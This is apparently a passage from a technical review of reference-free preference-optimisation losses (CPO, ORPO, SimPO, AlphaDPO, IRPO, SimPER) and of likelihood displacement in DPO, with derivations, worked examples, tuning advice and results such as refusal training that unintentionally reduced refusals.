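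This restraint is strong at the settings Meng and colleagues tried, with $\lambda$ fixed at 1 and $\beta$ no higher than 0.1. The likelihood term pushes up each preferred token's log-probability with a coefficient of 1, while the pair term's coefficient is at most 0.1. In this form, CPO is mostly fine-tuning on preferred responses, with a mild contrast added. A developer should check whether their training library sums or averages the likelihood term over tokens, because for a 300-token response the choice changes the term's weight 300-fold.

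CPO's pair term does not correct for length. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO's answers were 48% longer than SimPO's with the instruction-tuned Mistral, but slightly shorter with the Mistral base model.

### ORPO: an odds ratio added to fine-tuning

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) grew out of an observation about supervised fine-tuning. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred responses in a dialogue dataset and tracked the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses. The two rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more likely than the preferred ones. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the general style of the data, which both kinds of response share, but does not penalise the unwanted parts.

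Their remedy was to put a penalty into the fine-tuning itself, so that one training stage does the work of two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\ell_\theta(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w)}{1-p_\theta(y_w)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l)}{1-p_\theta(y_l)}\right)$$

The ratio $p/(1-p)$ is the odds, so a probability of 0.75 has odds of 3. Because $p_\theta$ is a per-token average, these odds differ from the odds of the model producing the whole response, which are close to zero for any text of normal length.

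With $\delta=\big[1+\text{odds}(y_w)/\text{odds}(y_l)\big]^{-1}$, the gradient of the odds term, before multiplying by $\lambda$, is

$$-\,\delta\left(\frac{\nabla_\theta\ell_\theta(y_w)}{1-p_\theta(y_w)}-\frac{\nabla_\theta\ell_\theta(y_l)}{1-p_\theta(y_l)}\right)$$

The weight $\delta$ shrinks to zero as the odds of the preferred response grow relative to those of the rejected one. The published version of this gradient lacks the minus sign. The factor $1/(1-p)$ is close to 1 for an unlikely response and reaches 10 when $p$ is 0.9, so the denominators amplify the gradient most for responses the model is already likely to produce. Hong and colleagues write that this amplification happens when a response is unlikely, which is incorrect.

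Zhao and colleagues show that when the two per-token probabilities are close, ORPO's odds term is nearly the same as a length-normalised DPO loss without a reference, with $1/(1-p_\theta(y_l))$ in place of $\beta$. ORPO therefore has an effective $\beta$, but its value depends on the model's confidence for each pair, and the developer cannot tune it.

Without a reference, the likelihood term restrains the policy in ORPO, as it does in CPO. Hong and colleagues set the penalty's weight $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25, so the penalty is a small correction to ordinary fine-tuning.

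The one-stage design also removes the need to start from a fine-tuned checkpoint. ORPO turned pre-trained Llama 2 7B into a usable assistant with the UltraFeedback pairs alone, scoring 9.44% on AlpacaEval 2 against 4.96% for Meta's own chat version. The ORPO paper also tried fine-tuning followed by DPO, but the resulting Llama 2 model's output could not be scored, which suggests a badly configured baseline. When Meng and colleagues ran ORPO from a fine-tuned checkpoint, it did better than from the base model. The single stage therefore saves effort but sacrifices some quality if a good checkpoint is available.

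### SimPO: average log-probability and a target margin

SimPO has no likelihood term. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l)-\gamma\big)$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\beta\,s_\theta\big(\nabla_\theta\ell_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\ell_\theta(y_l)\big),\qquad s_\theta=\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l)-\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w)+\gamma\big)$$

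A long response has a low log-probability under both the policy and the reference, so DPO removes part of the length effect when it subtracts the reference's log-probability. SimPO has no reference and removes the effect directly by dividing the policy's log-probability by the response's length.

The target margin $\gamma$ has the other role, which is to set how far each pair has to move. Since $\beta$ multiplies the scores, the weight $s_\theta$ falls to one half when the gap in average log-probability reaches $\gamma/\beta$. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, that gap is 0.5, so the preferred response's per-token probability is about 1.6 times the rejected one's. The weight does not fall to 0.1 until the ratio is about 5. With $\gamma=0$, the weight would fall to one half as soon as the two responses had equal average log-probabilities.

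A $\beta$ of 2 can't be compared directly with DPO's 0.1 because the two multiply different quantities. For a 200-token response, dividing by length gives each token a coefficient of 0.01. DPO gives each token the same coefficient when $\beta=0.01$, the value that worked best on Mistral in Liu and colleagues' tests.

As in DPO, nothing in the loss holds up the preferred response's probability, so both averages can fall together.

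### The same pair under each loss

In this example, the preferred response has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −12 under the policy and −14 under the reference. The rejected response has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −20 under the policy and −18 under the reference. The table shows how each loss scores the pair. The last two columns give the size of the gradient for each token's log-probability, which training pushes up for the preferred response and down for the rejected one. All figures leave out the likelihood terms, and the ORPO row is before multiplication by $\lambda$.

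| Loss | Preferred score | Rejected score | Pair term | Push per preferred token | Push per rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF, $\delta=1$ | −12 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CPO, $\beta=0.1$ | −1.2 | −2.0 | 0.37 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.51 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| RRHF | −1.2 | −1.0 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| ORPO, odds term | −0.84 | −0.54 | 0.85 | 0.082 | 0.045 |
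| SimPO, $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$ | −2.4 | −2.0 | 1.62 | 0.160 | 0.080 |

SLiC-HF, CPO and DPO score the preferred response higher, so they rank the pair correctly. RRHF, ORPO and SimPO rank it wrongly because they compare average log-probabilities per token. The preferred response averages −1.2 (a per-token probability of 0.30) and the rejected one averages −1.0 (0.37). The rejected response has a lower total only because it has twice as many tokens, and SLiC-HF and CPO compare totals.

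DPO agrees with CPO on this pair, but for a different reason. It compares each response's log-probability with its value under the reference, and the preferred response has gained 2 units while the rejected one has lost 2. If the reference log-probabilities had been −10 and −22 instead, DPO would rank the pair incorrectly, with a loss of 0.91, while CPO's pair term would still be 0.37.

SimPO's value is higher than ORPO's mainly because of the margin. Without it, SimPO's loss would be 0.91.

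Whether the average or the total log-probability is the right measure depends on how text is generated. Meng and colleagues present the average as the quantity that guides generation, which is true for beam search, a decoding method that ranks candidate texts by this average. In plain sampling, the total determines a response's probability, and this policy is about 3,000 times as likely to write the preferred response as the rejected one. The better argument for averaging is how training on totals affects the model.

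### What length normalisation contributed

If the preferred response is shorter, as in the worked pair, a loss based on totals already ranks the pair correctly, so the pair's weight is low and the model learns little from it. If the labels are swapped, the 20-token response becomes the preferred one. Its per-token probability is already higher than the short response's, but CPO's pair term is now 1.17, and the totals are not level until the long response's average log-probability per token reaches −0.6, which means raising its per-token probability from 0.37 to 0.55. Training on totals therefore inflates the probability of tokens in long responses, regardless of the responses' quality.

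Meng and colleagues found both effects in 2024 when they trained SimPO without dividing by length. On pairs whose preferred response was shorter, the model still gave the rejected response the higher average log-probability. Full SimPO ranked pairs correctly on average at every difference in length. On held-out data, the rank correlation between a response's average log-probability and its length was 0.82 without length normalisation and 0.34 with it. For DPO it was 0.59, which fits the idea that a reference only partly corrects for length.

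The Mistral base model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and its outputs became about a quarter longer, with long repetitive passages. The instruction-tuned Mistral's score fell from 32.1% to 19.1% even though its outputs on that benchmark became slightly shorter, so verbosity cannot fully explain the lower scores.

Zhao and colleagues tested the same change on DPO, keeping the reference. Their DPO-trained Llama 3 8B went from 41.9% to 44.3%, and its answers became about 10% shorter. Of the components they tested one at a time, length normalisation gave the largest gain, averaged over two judges.

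### What the margin contributed

Setting the margin $\gamma$ to zero lowered the Mistral base score from 21.5% to 16.8%. The instruction-tuned Mistral score fell only from 32.1% to 30.9%, but its tuned margin was 0.3, so setting it to zero was a small change.

As the margin $\gamma$ increased, SimPO ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate rose at first and then fell. A larger margin also lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses, and Meng and colleagues warn that this can eventually make the model degenerate. Ranking accuracy is therefore a poor guide to choosing $\gamma$, as it is for DPO's $\beta$, so a developer has to generate text at several values of $\gamma$ and judge it.

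It is less clear why a margin helps. Adding $\gamma$ to DPO does not help, which suggests that a wider gap is not useful in itself. In Meng and colleagues' tests, it moved DPO from 15.1% to 15.2% on the Mistral base model and from 26.8% to 23.0% on the instruction-tuned one. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO's score fell steadily as the margin grew. They concluded that the margin stands in for an imaginary reference policy that favours the preferred response by the same per-token amount in every pair. On this view, DPO does not benefit from a margin because it already has a reference.

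Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaDPO*, instead describe SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference distribution, much as Çağatan and Akgün do, but this does not explain the margin. A positive margin requires a reference that already encodes which response the annotator preferred. Zhao and colleagues make that assumption explicit. Their interpretation also explains why the same constant cannot suit every pair, because no real policy would separate an obvious pair and a near-tie by the same amount.

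### Adapting the margin to each pair

AlphaDPO addresses this defect, the single margin for all pairs. It brings back the frozen reference, this time to set the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AlphaDPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_w)-\beta\,\ell_\theta(y_l)-\big[\gamma+\alpha M^*\big]\Big),\qquad M=\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})$$

$M$ is the gap between DPO's implicit rewards, which measures how far the policy has already moved in the labelled direction. $M^*$ is $M$ standardised to zero mean and unit variance over the dataset. A pair gets a margin above $\gamma$ if the policy has moved more than average on it, and below $\gamma$ if it has moved less. This is the reverse of DPO, where progress on a pair reduces its weight. It presumably helps with noisy data, because the policy tends to move less on mislabelled pairs, which therefore get small margins. With $\alpha=0$ the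 loss is SimPO.

The training code has to treat the bracketed margin as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise, training can lower the loss by shrinking the margin instead of widening the gap. When Wu and colleagues removed this safeguard, the win rate of their best Llama 3 model fell from 58.7% to 2.7%.

With the safeguard in place, the adaptive margin raised the score from SimPO's 55.6% to 58.7% on Llama 3 and from 30.2% to 32.3% on Mistral. However, it adds a third hyperparameter and requires a reference policy again, and the best value of $\alpha$ differed between the two chat benchmarks.

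Zhao and colleagues also reintroduced the reference by mixing a fixed margin with the real reference's length-normalised margin. On the length-normalised DPO model, this raised the score from 44.3% to 47.5%. This method too adds a mixing coefficient to tune.

*IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead aims to remove the margin hyperparameter by estimating the margin from the preference data. Its method, implicit policy regularised preference optimisation, follows DPO's derivation but changes the objective in two ways. It keeps the policy close to $\pi_w$, the unknown policy that wrote the preferred responses, rather than to the starting checkpoint. It also adds a penalty of $\beta\log\pi_l(y\mid x)$ to the reward, where $\pi_l$ is the unknown policy that wrote the rejected responses. Solving for the reward and taking the difference between the two responses, as in DPO, gives a loss with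 the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ in place of the reference policy.

Neither policy is available, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. If $d(x,y)$ is the probability a well-trained classifier gives to a response being a preferred one, then $d/(1-d)$ equals $\pi_w/\pi_l$. The margin for a pair becomes

$$\gamma'(x,y_w,y_l)=\beta\left[\log\frac{d(x,y_w)}{1-d(x,y_w)}-\log\frac{d(x,y_l)}{1-d(x,y_l)}\right]$$

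With $\beta=0.1$, the margin is 0.44 when the classifier gives the two responses 0.9 and 0.1, but only 0.04 when it gives them 0.55 and 0.45, so obvious pairs get wider margins than near-ties. A second version divides each part by the length of its response, as SimPO does.

IRPO needs no reference policy, but its classifier is itself a language model. Jang and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter model for Llama 3 8B and a full 7-billion-parameter one for Mistral. An IRPO run took 3.7 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, compared with 1.5 hours for SimPO, but tuning IRPO took less time overall because there were fewer settings to try. Their search for SimPO covered 18 combinations of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ and took 27 hours, while IRPO needed three runs totalling 11 hours. AlphaDPO needed 48 hours for 24 combinations.

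The length-normalised IRPO scored 2.2 to 4.8 points lower than fully tuned SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 in three of four settings. In the fourth, Llama 3 trained on pairs labelled by a stronger reward model, it scored 1.6 points higher. SimPO may not have been at its best there, because Jang and colleagues searched margins only up to 1.6, while Meng and colleagues had used a margin of 3 in that setting. IRPO is better described as a method that needs less tuning and comes close to SimPO, rather than as an improvement on it.

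The same experiments are evidence against using AlphaDPO. It beat SimPO only in that fourth setting. Llama 3's score on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, fell from 62.4% to 37.0% after training with AlphaDPO, compared with 54.6% after SimPO.

### SimPER: removing both hyperparameters

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, dropped $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together. Their loss is the difference between the two per-token probabilities:

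$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}}=-p_\theta(y_w)+p_\theta(y_l)$$

The name refers to perplexity, a standard measure of how surprising a model finds a text, which is $1/p_\theta$. The worked pair has a loss of $-0.30+0.37=0.07$. Without a logarithm or a sigmoid there is nothing to scale, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}}=-\big(p_\theta(y_w)\,\nabla_\theta\ell_\theta(y_w)-p_\theta(y_l)\,\nabla_\theta\ell_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

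Besides reducing the need for tuning, SimPER addresses an imbalance in how DPO and SimPO treat the two responses. Xiao and colleagues note that the gradient of a log-probability contains a factor of $1/p$, and they argue that the push on a rejected response can therefore dominate as its probability approaches zero. Their claim that the ratio of the two pushes becomes infinite is overstated, because the gradient of the probability itself also shrinks, but the practical point holds. In DPO and SimPO, one weight multiplies both log-probability gradients, so a rejected response that is already very unlikely still gets its full share of the push until the pair's weight fades. In SimPER, the push on each response is proportional to its own per-token probability, so a rejected response with a per-token probability of 0.01 hardly moves.

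The same property has a drawback that they do not discuss. A preferred response also gets a weak push if the model gives it a low probability. At a per-token probability of 0.05, it gets a sixth of the push it would get at 0.30, so SimPER learns most slowly from good answers that differ most from what the model usually writes. SimPER also has no weight that shrinks once a pair is ranked correctly, so it keeps pushing the preferred response up and the rejected one down.

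Length normalisation is also essential here. Without it, the Llama 3 base model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 62.6% to 46.9%, and its GSM8K score fell from 51.0% to 44.3%. Adding a reference also lowered both scores.

Xiao and colleagues report that SimPER's win rates are 0.9 to 5.7 points higher than SimPO's in all four of their settings. Jang and colleagues could not reproduce this. In their runs, SimPER scored 13.2% on the Mistral base model, where Xiao and colleagues report 22.4%, and 24.5% on the instruction-tuned Mistral, against 37.8%. SimPO beat it by 6 to 9 points in every setting. SimPER's loss has no hyperparameters, so the discrepancy must come from something else, such as the learning rate, the data or the evaluation. Even a loss without hyperparameters leaves the learning rate to tune, and the learning rate matters more when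 there is no $\beta$ to adjust.

### Starting values and sensitivities

SimPO has the most published settings of these losses. The table gives the values that Meng and colleagues settled on. It also includes the ratio $\gamma/\beta$ because this is the actual target gap per token.

| Starting model | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | $\gamma/\beta$ | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | $3\times10^{-7}$ |
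| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | $6\times10^{-7}$ |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | $10^{-6}$ |
| Same, pairs labelled by a stronger reward model | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | $10^{-6}$ |

The SimPO paper generally recommends a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5 and a $\gamma$ of 0.5 to 1.5, though three of its own five settings fall outside these ranges. A reasonable first run uses $\beta=2$, $\gamma=1$, a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a batch size of 128 and one pass over the data. A learning rate of $10^{-6}$ sharply reduced Llama 3's mathematics score.

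After that, most of the search should be over $\gamma$. Jang and colleagues held $\beta$ at 2.5 on Llama 3, varied $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 1.4 and found the win rate highly sensitive to it. Changing $\beta$ with $\gamma$ fixed also changes the target gap, so a search over $\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$ is easier to interpret. More passes over the data are unlikely to help. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, going from one pass to three raised SimPO only from 48.0% to 48.4%, but DPO from 38.0% to 43.7%.

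For CPO, the usual first choice is $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, followed by $\beta$ values of 0.05 and 0.01. For ORPO, a good starting value is $\lambda=0.1$. Hong and colleagues used that value for Mistral, 0.2 for Llama 2 and 0.25 for the smaller Phi-2, while Meng and colleagues searched as high as 2. Length-normalised IRPO needs tuning only for $\beta$, and the values to try are 2.0, 2.5 and 10. AlphaDPO makes sense only after SimPO is working, with $\alpha$ between 0.01 and 0.2.

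The choice also depends on the starting checkpoint and the number of training runs available. ORPO suits a developer who has preference pairs and a base model but no fine-tuned checkpoint. SimPO suits one who has a good checkpoint and time for a dozen or more runs, as it has the strongest record on chat benchmarks. A developer with time for only a few runs could try IRPO or SimPER, but should also run DPO with a small $\beta$ for comparison, since the evidence for both newer losses is limited and, for SimPER, contradictory.

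## Checking whether training lowers the probability of preferred responses

Likelihood displacement, in which preferred responses become less likely while the loss improves, can be large even when the loss is low. Suppose DPO training lowers a preferred response's log-probability by 5 relative to the reference, and the rejected response's by 25. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −2.5, so the pair's loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, but the preferred response becomes about 150 times less likely. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so a developer has to track both log-probabilities to notice the displacement.

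Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement and measured it by the average log-probability of the preferred responses in a dataset. The harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. Displacement is benign if they are as good as the preferred response, for instance because they say the same thing in other words, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. There is more room for benign displacement when a prompt has many good answers, as a request for advice does, than when it has few, as a mathematics problem does. Razin and colleagues suggest that this is why DPO often lowers scores on reasoning benchmarks.

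### Displacement with one prompt and one token

Researchers had previously attributed displacement to limited model capacity, long responses or conflicts between training examples. Razin and colleagues removed all three factors by training on a single prompt in each run, with one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model would say a given statement. After one pass of supervised fine-tuning on such prompts, they ran 100 steps of DPO with $\beta=0.1$ on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this up to ten times for each pair of answers. They discarded runs in which the loss rose at any step.

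The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs, and the kinds of token that gained probability.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall | Gains with the same meaning | Gains with another meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | spellings of "yes" | none |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | spellings of "no" | spellings of "yes" |
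| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | spellings of "yes" | none |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | spellings of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | spellings of "yes" | none |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | spellings of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The harmful shifts all came from pairs with similar meanings. For example, training OLMo to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely. The size of the fall in the preferred response's probability is a poor guide to harm. The largest fall in the table, for Llama's "Yes", was harmless because the probability went to the same word in lower case or with a space in front.

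The harmful shifts were also brief. In OLMo's "No over Never" runs, "Yes" had gained in all eight kept runs after 5 steps, by 0.40 on average, but by step 25 the largest gains were for spellings of "no". In Gemma's runs, each opposite-meaning token was among the top three gainers at step 5 in at most two runs out of ten. Llama's "Sure" recovered from its fall, and after 100 steps its probability was about 0.86 higher than at the start. The experiment shows that DPO can push a model towards the opposite of the preferred answer, but the damage in such a small setting depends heavily on when training stops.

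### Why similar responses pull each other down

A language model turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $W_z$, the unembedding. The token's logit, which is its score before conversion to a probability, is the inner product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$. To widen the gap between the logits of a preferred token $y_w$ and a rejected token $y_l$, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$. This also raises the logit of every other token whose unembedding has a positive inner product with that direction.

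A made-up two-dimensional example shows how "Yes" can benefit. The first coordinate stands for agreement and the second for plainness, with "No" at (−1, 1), "Never" at (−1.5, −1) and "Yes" at (1, 1). The direction from "Never" to "No" is (0.5, 2), in which most of their shared meaning, disagreement, has cancelled out. A step of half that vector raises the logit of "No" by 0.75 and that of "Yes" by 1.25, and lowers that of "Never" by about 1.4. If the probabilities of "No", "Yes" and "Never" start at 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02, they become about 0.60, 0.40 and 0.002. The preference loss improves because "No" becomes much more likely relative to "Never", even though the probability of "No" falls and that of "Yes" rises.

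The example holds the unembeddings fixed. Razin and colleagues let both kinds of vector change, treating the hidden embeddings as free parameters, and found that the preferred token's log-probability is pushed down more strongly the larger this quantity is:

$$\langle W_{y_w},W_{y_l}\rangle+\sum_{z\neq y_w,y_l}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\,W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

The first term measures how similar the two answers are. The second measures how far other likely tokens lie in the direction of the update.

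For responses of many tokens, the hidden embeddings along the two texts matter as well. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

With $H_w=(3,1)$, a rejected response with $H_l=(4,2)$ gives a score of 14 − 10 = 4, while one with $H_l=(1,-2)$ gives 1 − 10 = −9. A higher score predicts more displacement. The formula simplifies the theory, in which each pair of token positions has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues set all these coefficients to one because, on average, more than 69% of them were positive.

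The simplified score predicted displacement well in their test. They scored pairs from UltraFeedback, took groups of 512 pairs from five points between the lowest and highest scores, and ran DPO on each group separately. In every model, the higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost. In the lowest-scoring groups, the preferred responses became more likely. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

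Scoring a dataset takes one forward pass. But CHES favours one kind of pair for a reason unrelated to meaning. Nearly all the inner products between hidden embeddings are positive in current models, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms and raises the score. A length-normalised version corrects this by dividing $H_w$ and $H_l$ by the lengths of their responses:

$$\overline{\text{CHES}}_x(y_w,y_l)=\Big\langle\frac{H_w}{|y_w|},\frac{H_l}{|y_l|}\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert\frac{H_w}{|y_w|}\Big\rVert^2$$

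### Refusal training that made a model comply

Razin and colleagues then looked for cases where displacement would cause harm in practice. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, and tried to make them refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to each of the 450 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. They treated refusals as preferred over non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose between two responses of the same type.

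After one pass of DPO on about 370 prompts, Llama's refusal rate on them fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on held-out prompts dropped similarly, although nothing in the training data rewarded compliance over refusal. This was probably because both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Most pairs therefore trained the model to prefer one refusal to another, as in "No" over "Never", which made refusals in general less likely and compliant answers more likely. DPO had the same effect when it used only the pairs with two refusals, and when it used only the pairs with two non-refusals.

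The length-normalised score ranked same-type pairs as the riskiest. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised term on the preferred responses, with a tuned weight, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. DPO also caused no displacement on human-labelled pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal, written by a range of models.

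The filtering result may not be due only to which pairs were kept, because filtering also shortened training. Five per cent of the training set is about 18 pairs, which gives about one weight update in a single pass with a batch size of 32, compared with about 12 for the full set. Less training could explain why the probability of preferred responses did not drop, but it can't explain why refusals rose. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would separate the effect of less training from the effect of choosing particular pairs. Filtering also stopped working when more than 15% of the pairs were kept, so using it on a general-purpose dataset would mean discarding most of the data.

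The learning rate was $5\times10^{-6}$, the largest at which the loss still fell and ten times a sensible first choice for SimPO. A lower rate might preserve more refusals. Razin and colleagues do not claim that such failures are common, and they think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following. But data sampled from an already well-behaved model will contain many pairs of near-equivalent responses, and those are the pairs that can cause such failures.

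### Pushing down an unlikely response

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, proposed another mechanism, the squeezing effect, which needs no similarity between the responses. It follows from the softmax, the function that converts logits into probabilities. Lowering the log-probability of a token $d$ with a step of size $\eta$ changes the logit $z_i$ of each token by

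$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,\big(\pi_i-\mathbb{1}[i=d]\big)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the token's current probability and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[i=d]$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for the rest. A token that is already likely gets a large increase and an unlikely one gets almost none.

The table applies a single step with $\eta=1$ to four tokens whose logits can move freely.

| Token | Before | Push D down | Push A down | Push B up and D down |
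|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

Pushing down D, which was already unlikely, frees only 0.008 of probability, but A gains 0.10. Nearly all of that gain comes from B and C, which were not pushed down directly. Pushing down A, the most likely token, instead spreads its probability over all the other tokens. This is one reason to prefer rejected responses sampled from the policy itself, which are already fairly likely under it, over responses from other models.

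The last column shows a weakness in the explanation. When training also pushes up a preferred token B, the effects of raising B and lowering D cancel for every other token, and B becomes more likely. Razin and colleagues proved that with one-token answers and a fixed hidden embedding, the preferred token can never become less likely. Squeezing alone therefore can't explain displacement in their one-token experiments. In longer responses the cancellation is incomplete. Once the two responses differ, their later tokens appear in different contexts, so the push down on a rejected token has no matching push up in the same context.

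Ren and Sutherland tested for this effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They tracked the probability of the preferred and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions, and strings of random words. All of these became less likely during DPO. To see where the probability went, they recorded the model's most likely token at each position in the preferred responses. The total log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. A model that concentrates this much probability on its most likely tokens is prone to repeating phrases. The effect should be milder in ordinary runs, which usually make only one to three passes.

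As a remedy, they ran supervised fine-tuning on the rejected responses as well as the preferred ones before DPO, so that DPO would no longer be lowering the probability of text that was already unlikely. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one fine-tuned only on the preferred responses. After the model had gone through four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers in 69% of comparisons, and Claude preferred them in 60%.

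Later work found squeezing in other kinds of training. For models that take images as well as text, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces it to rejected responses that are too easy, because training still pushes these responses down disproportionately hard when the pair's loss is already small. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning on freshly sampled responses and uses a score to flag harmful tokens before each update.

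### When both probabilities move together

Preferred responses can fall, and rejected ones can also rise. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, explain both with one calculation. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. A small DPO step on one pair changes the log-probabilities by approximately

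$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

where $C$ is positive and combines the learning rate, $\beta$ and the pair's weight. Each response's change depends on the other's gradient through the inner product $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$, an effect they call gradient entanglement. The gap between the two responses always grows, or at worst stays the same, but the individual changes depend on the size of the inner product.

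Suppose $\lVert g_w\rVert^2=4$ and $\lVert g_l\rVert^2=9$. If the inner product is 2, the log-probability of the preferred response rises by 2 units and that of the rejected response falls by 7. If the inner product is 5, they fall by 1 and 4. If the two norms are swapped and the inner product stays at 5, both rise, by 4 and 1. A rise in both is a problem when training is meant to stop the model from producing the rejected text. When Yuan, Zeng and colleagues used DPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts, both log-probabilities tended to rise in Mistral 7B and to fall in Llama 3 8B.

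The inner product is large when the responses share wording. In a small test, GPT-2 labelled the sentiment of a sentence. When the answers were just "positive" and "negative", the preferred answer became more likely. When they were whole sentences that differed only in that word, the preferred answer became less likely, and its probability fell further when more words followed the differing one. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, but those for the identical surrounding words were closely aligned.

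Real datasets contain such pairs. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) quote an UltraFeedback question for which the preferred and the rejected response are both "Female." They also measured the gradients of a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the dataset's test pairs. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of the pairs and smaller than $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ for 81.7%. By the formula above, a DPO step on one of the remaining 18% would not lower the rejected response's probability. After DPO training, the average log-probability of preferred responses had fallen on held-out data too, so displacement is not confined to the training pairs.

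Entanglement and CHES are closely related. Razin and colleagues' theory also starts from the expression for the preferred response's change, and CHES approximates that expression, with the sign reversed, using only hidden embeddings. CHES therefore takes less compute than entanglement when scoring a whole dataset.

### Predictions for losses without a reference

Since the reference policy affects only the weight of a pair in DPO, none of the three mechanisms depends on it. What matters is how strongly a loss pushes on each response. If $d_w$ and $d_l$ are the sizes of the two pushes, the preferred response gains when

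$$\langle g_w,g_l\rangle<\frac{d_w}{d_l}\,\lVert g_w\rVert^2$$

For DPO, the ratio $d_w/d_l$ is 1. CPO's likelihood term adds only to $d_w$, so with the common settings $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.1$ the ratio is at least 11, and training should almost always make the preferred response more likely. ORPO should behave the same way because its likelihood term also dominates. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF, and the preferred responses became more likely in all three runs. The greater risk with these losses is that rejected responses also become more likely, as Hong and colleagues saw in plain supervised fine-tuning.

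For SimPO the ratio is $|y_l|/|y_w|$. If the rejected response is twice as long as the preferred one, the ratio is 2. The preferred and rejected responses that lost 1 and 4 units under DPO would then both gain under SimPO, in the proportion 3 to 1, because of length normalisation. If the preferred response is longer, the ratio is below 1, so the overall effect depends on the data. In Yuan, Zeng and colleagues' runs, SimPO widened the gap without reliably raising the preferred response's average log-probability. The length-normalised CHES score is the natural choice for screening SimPO data, since it has the same form as SimPO's condition.

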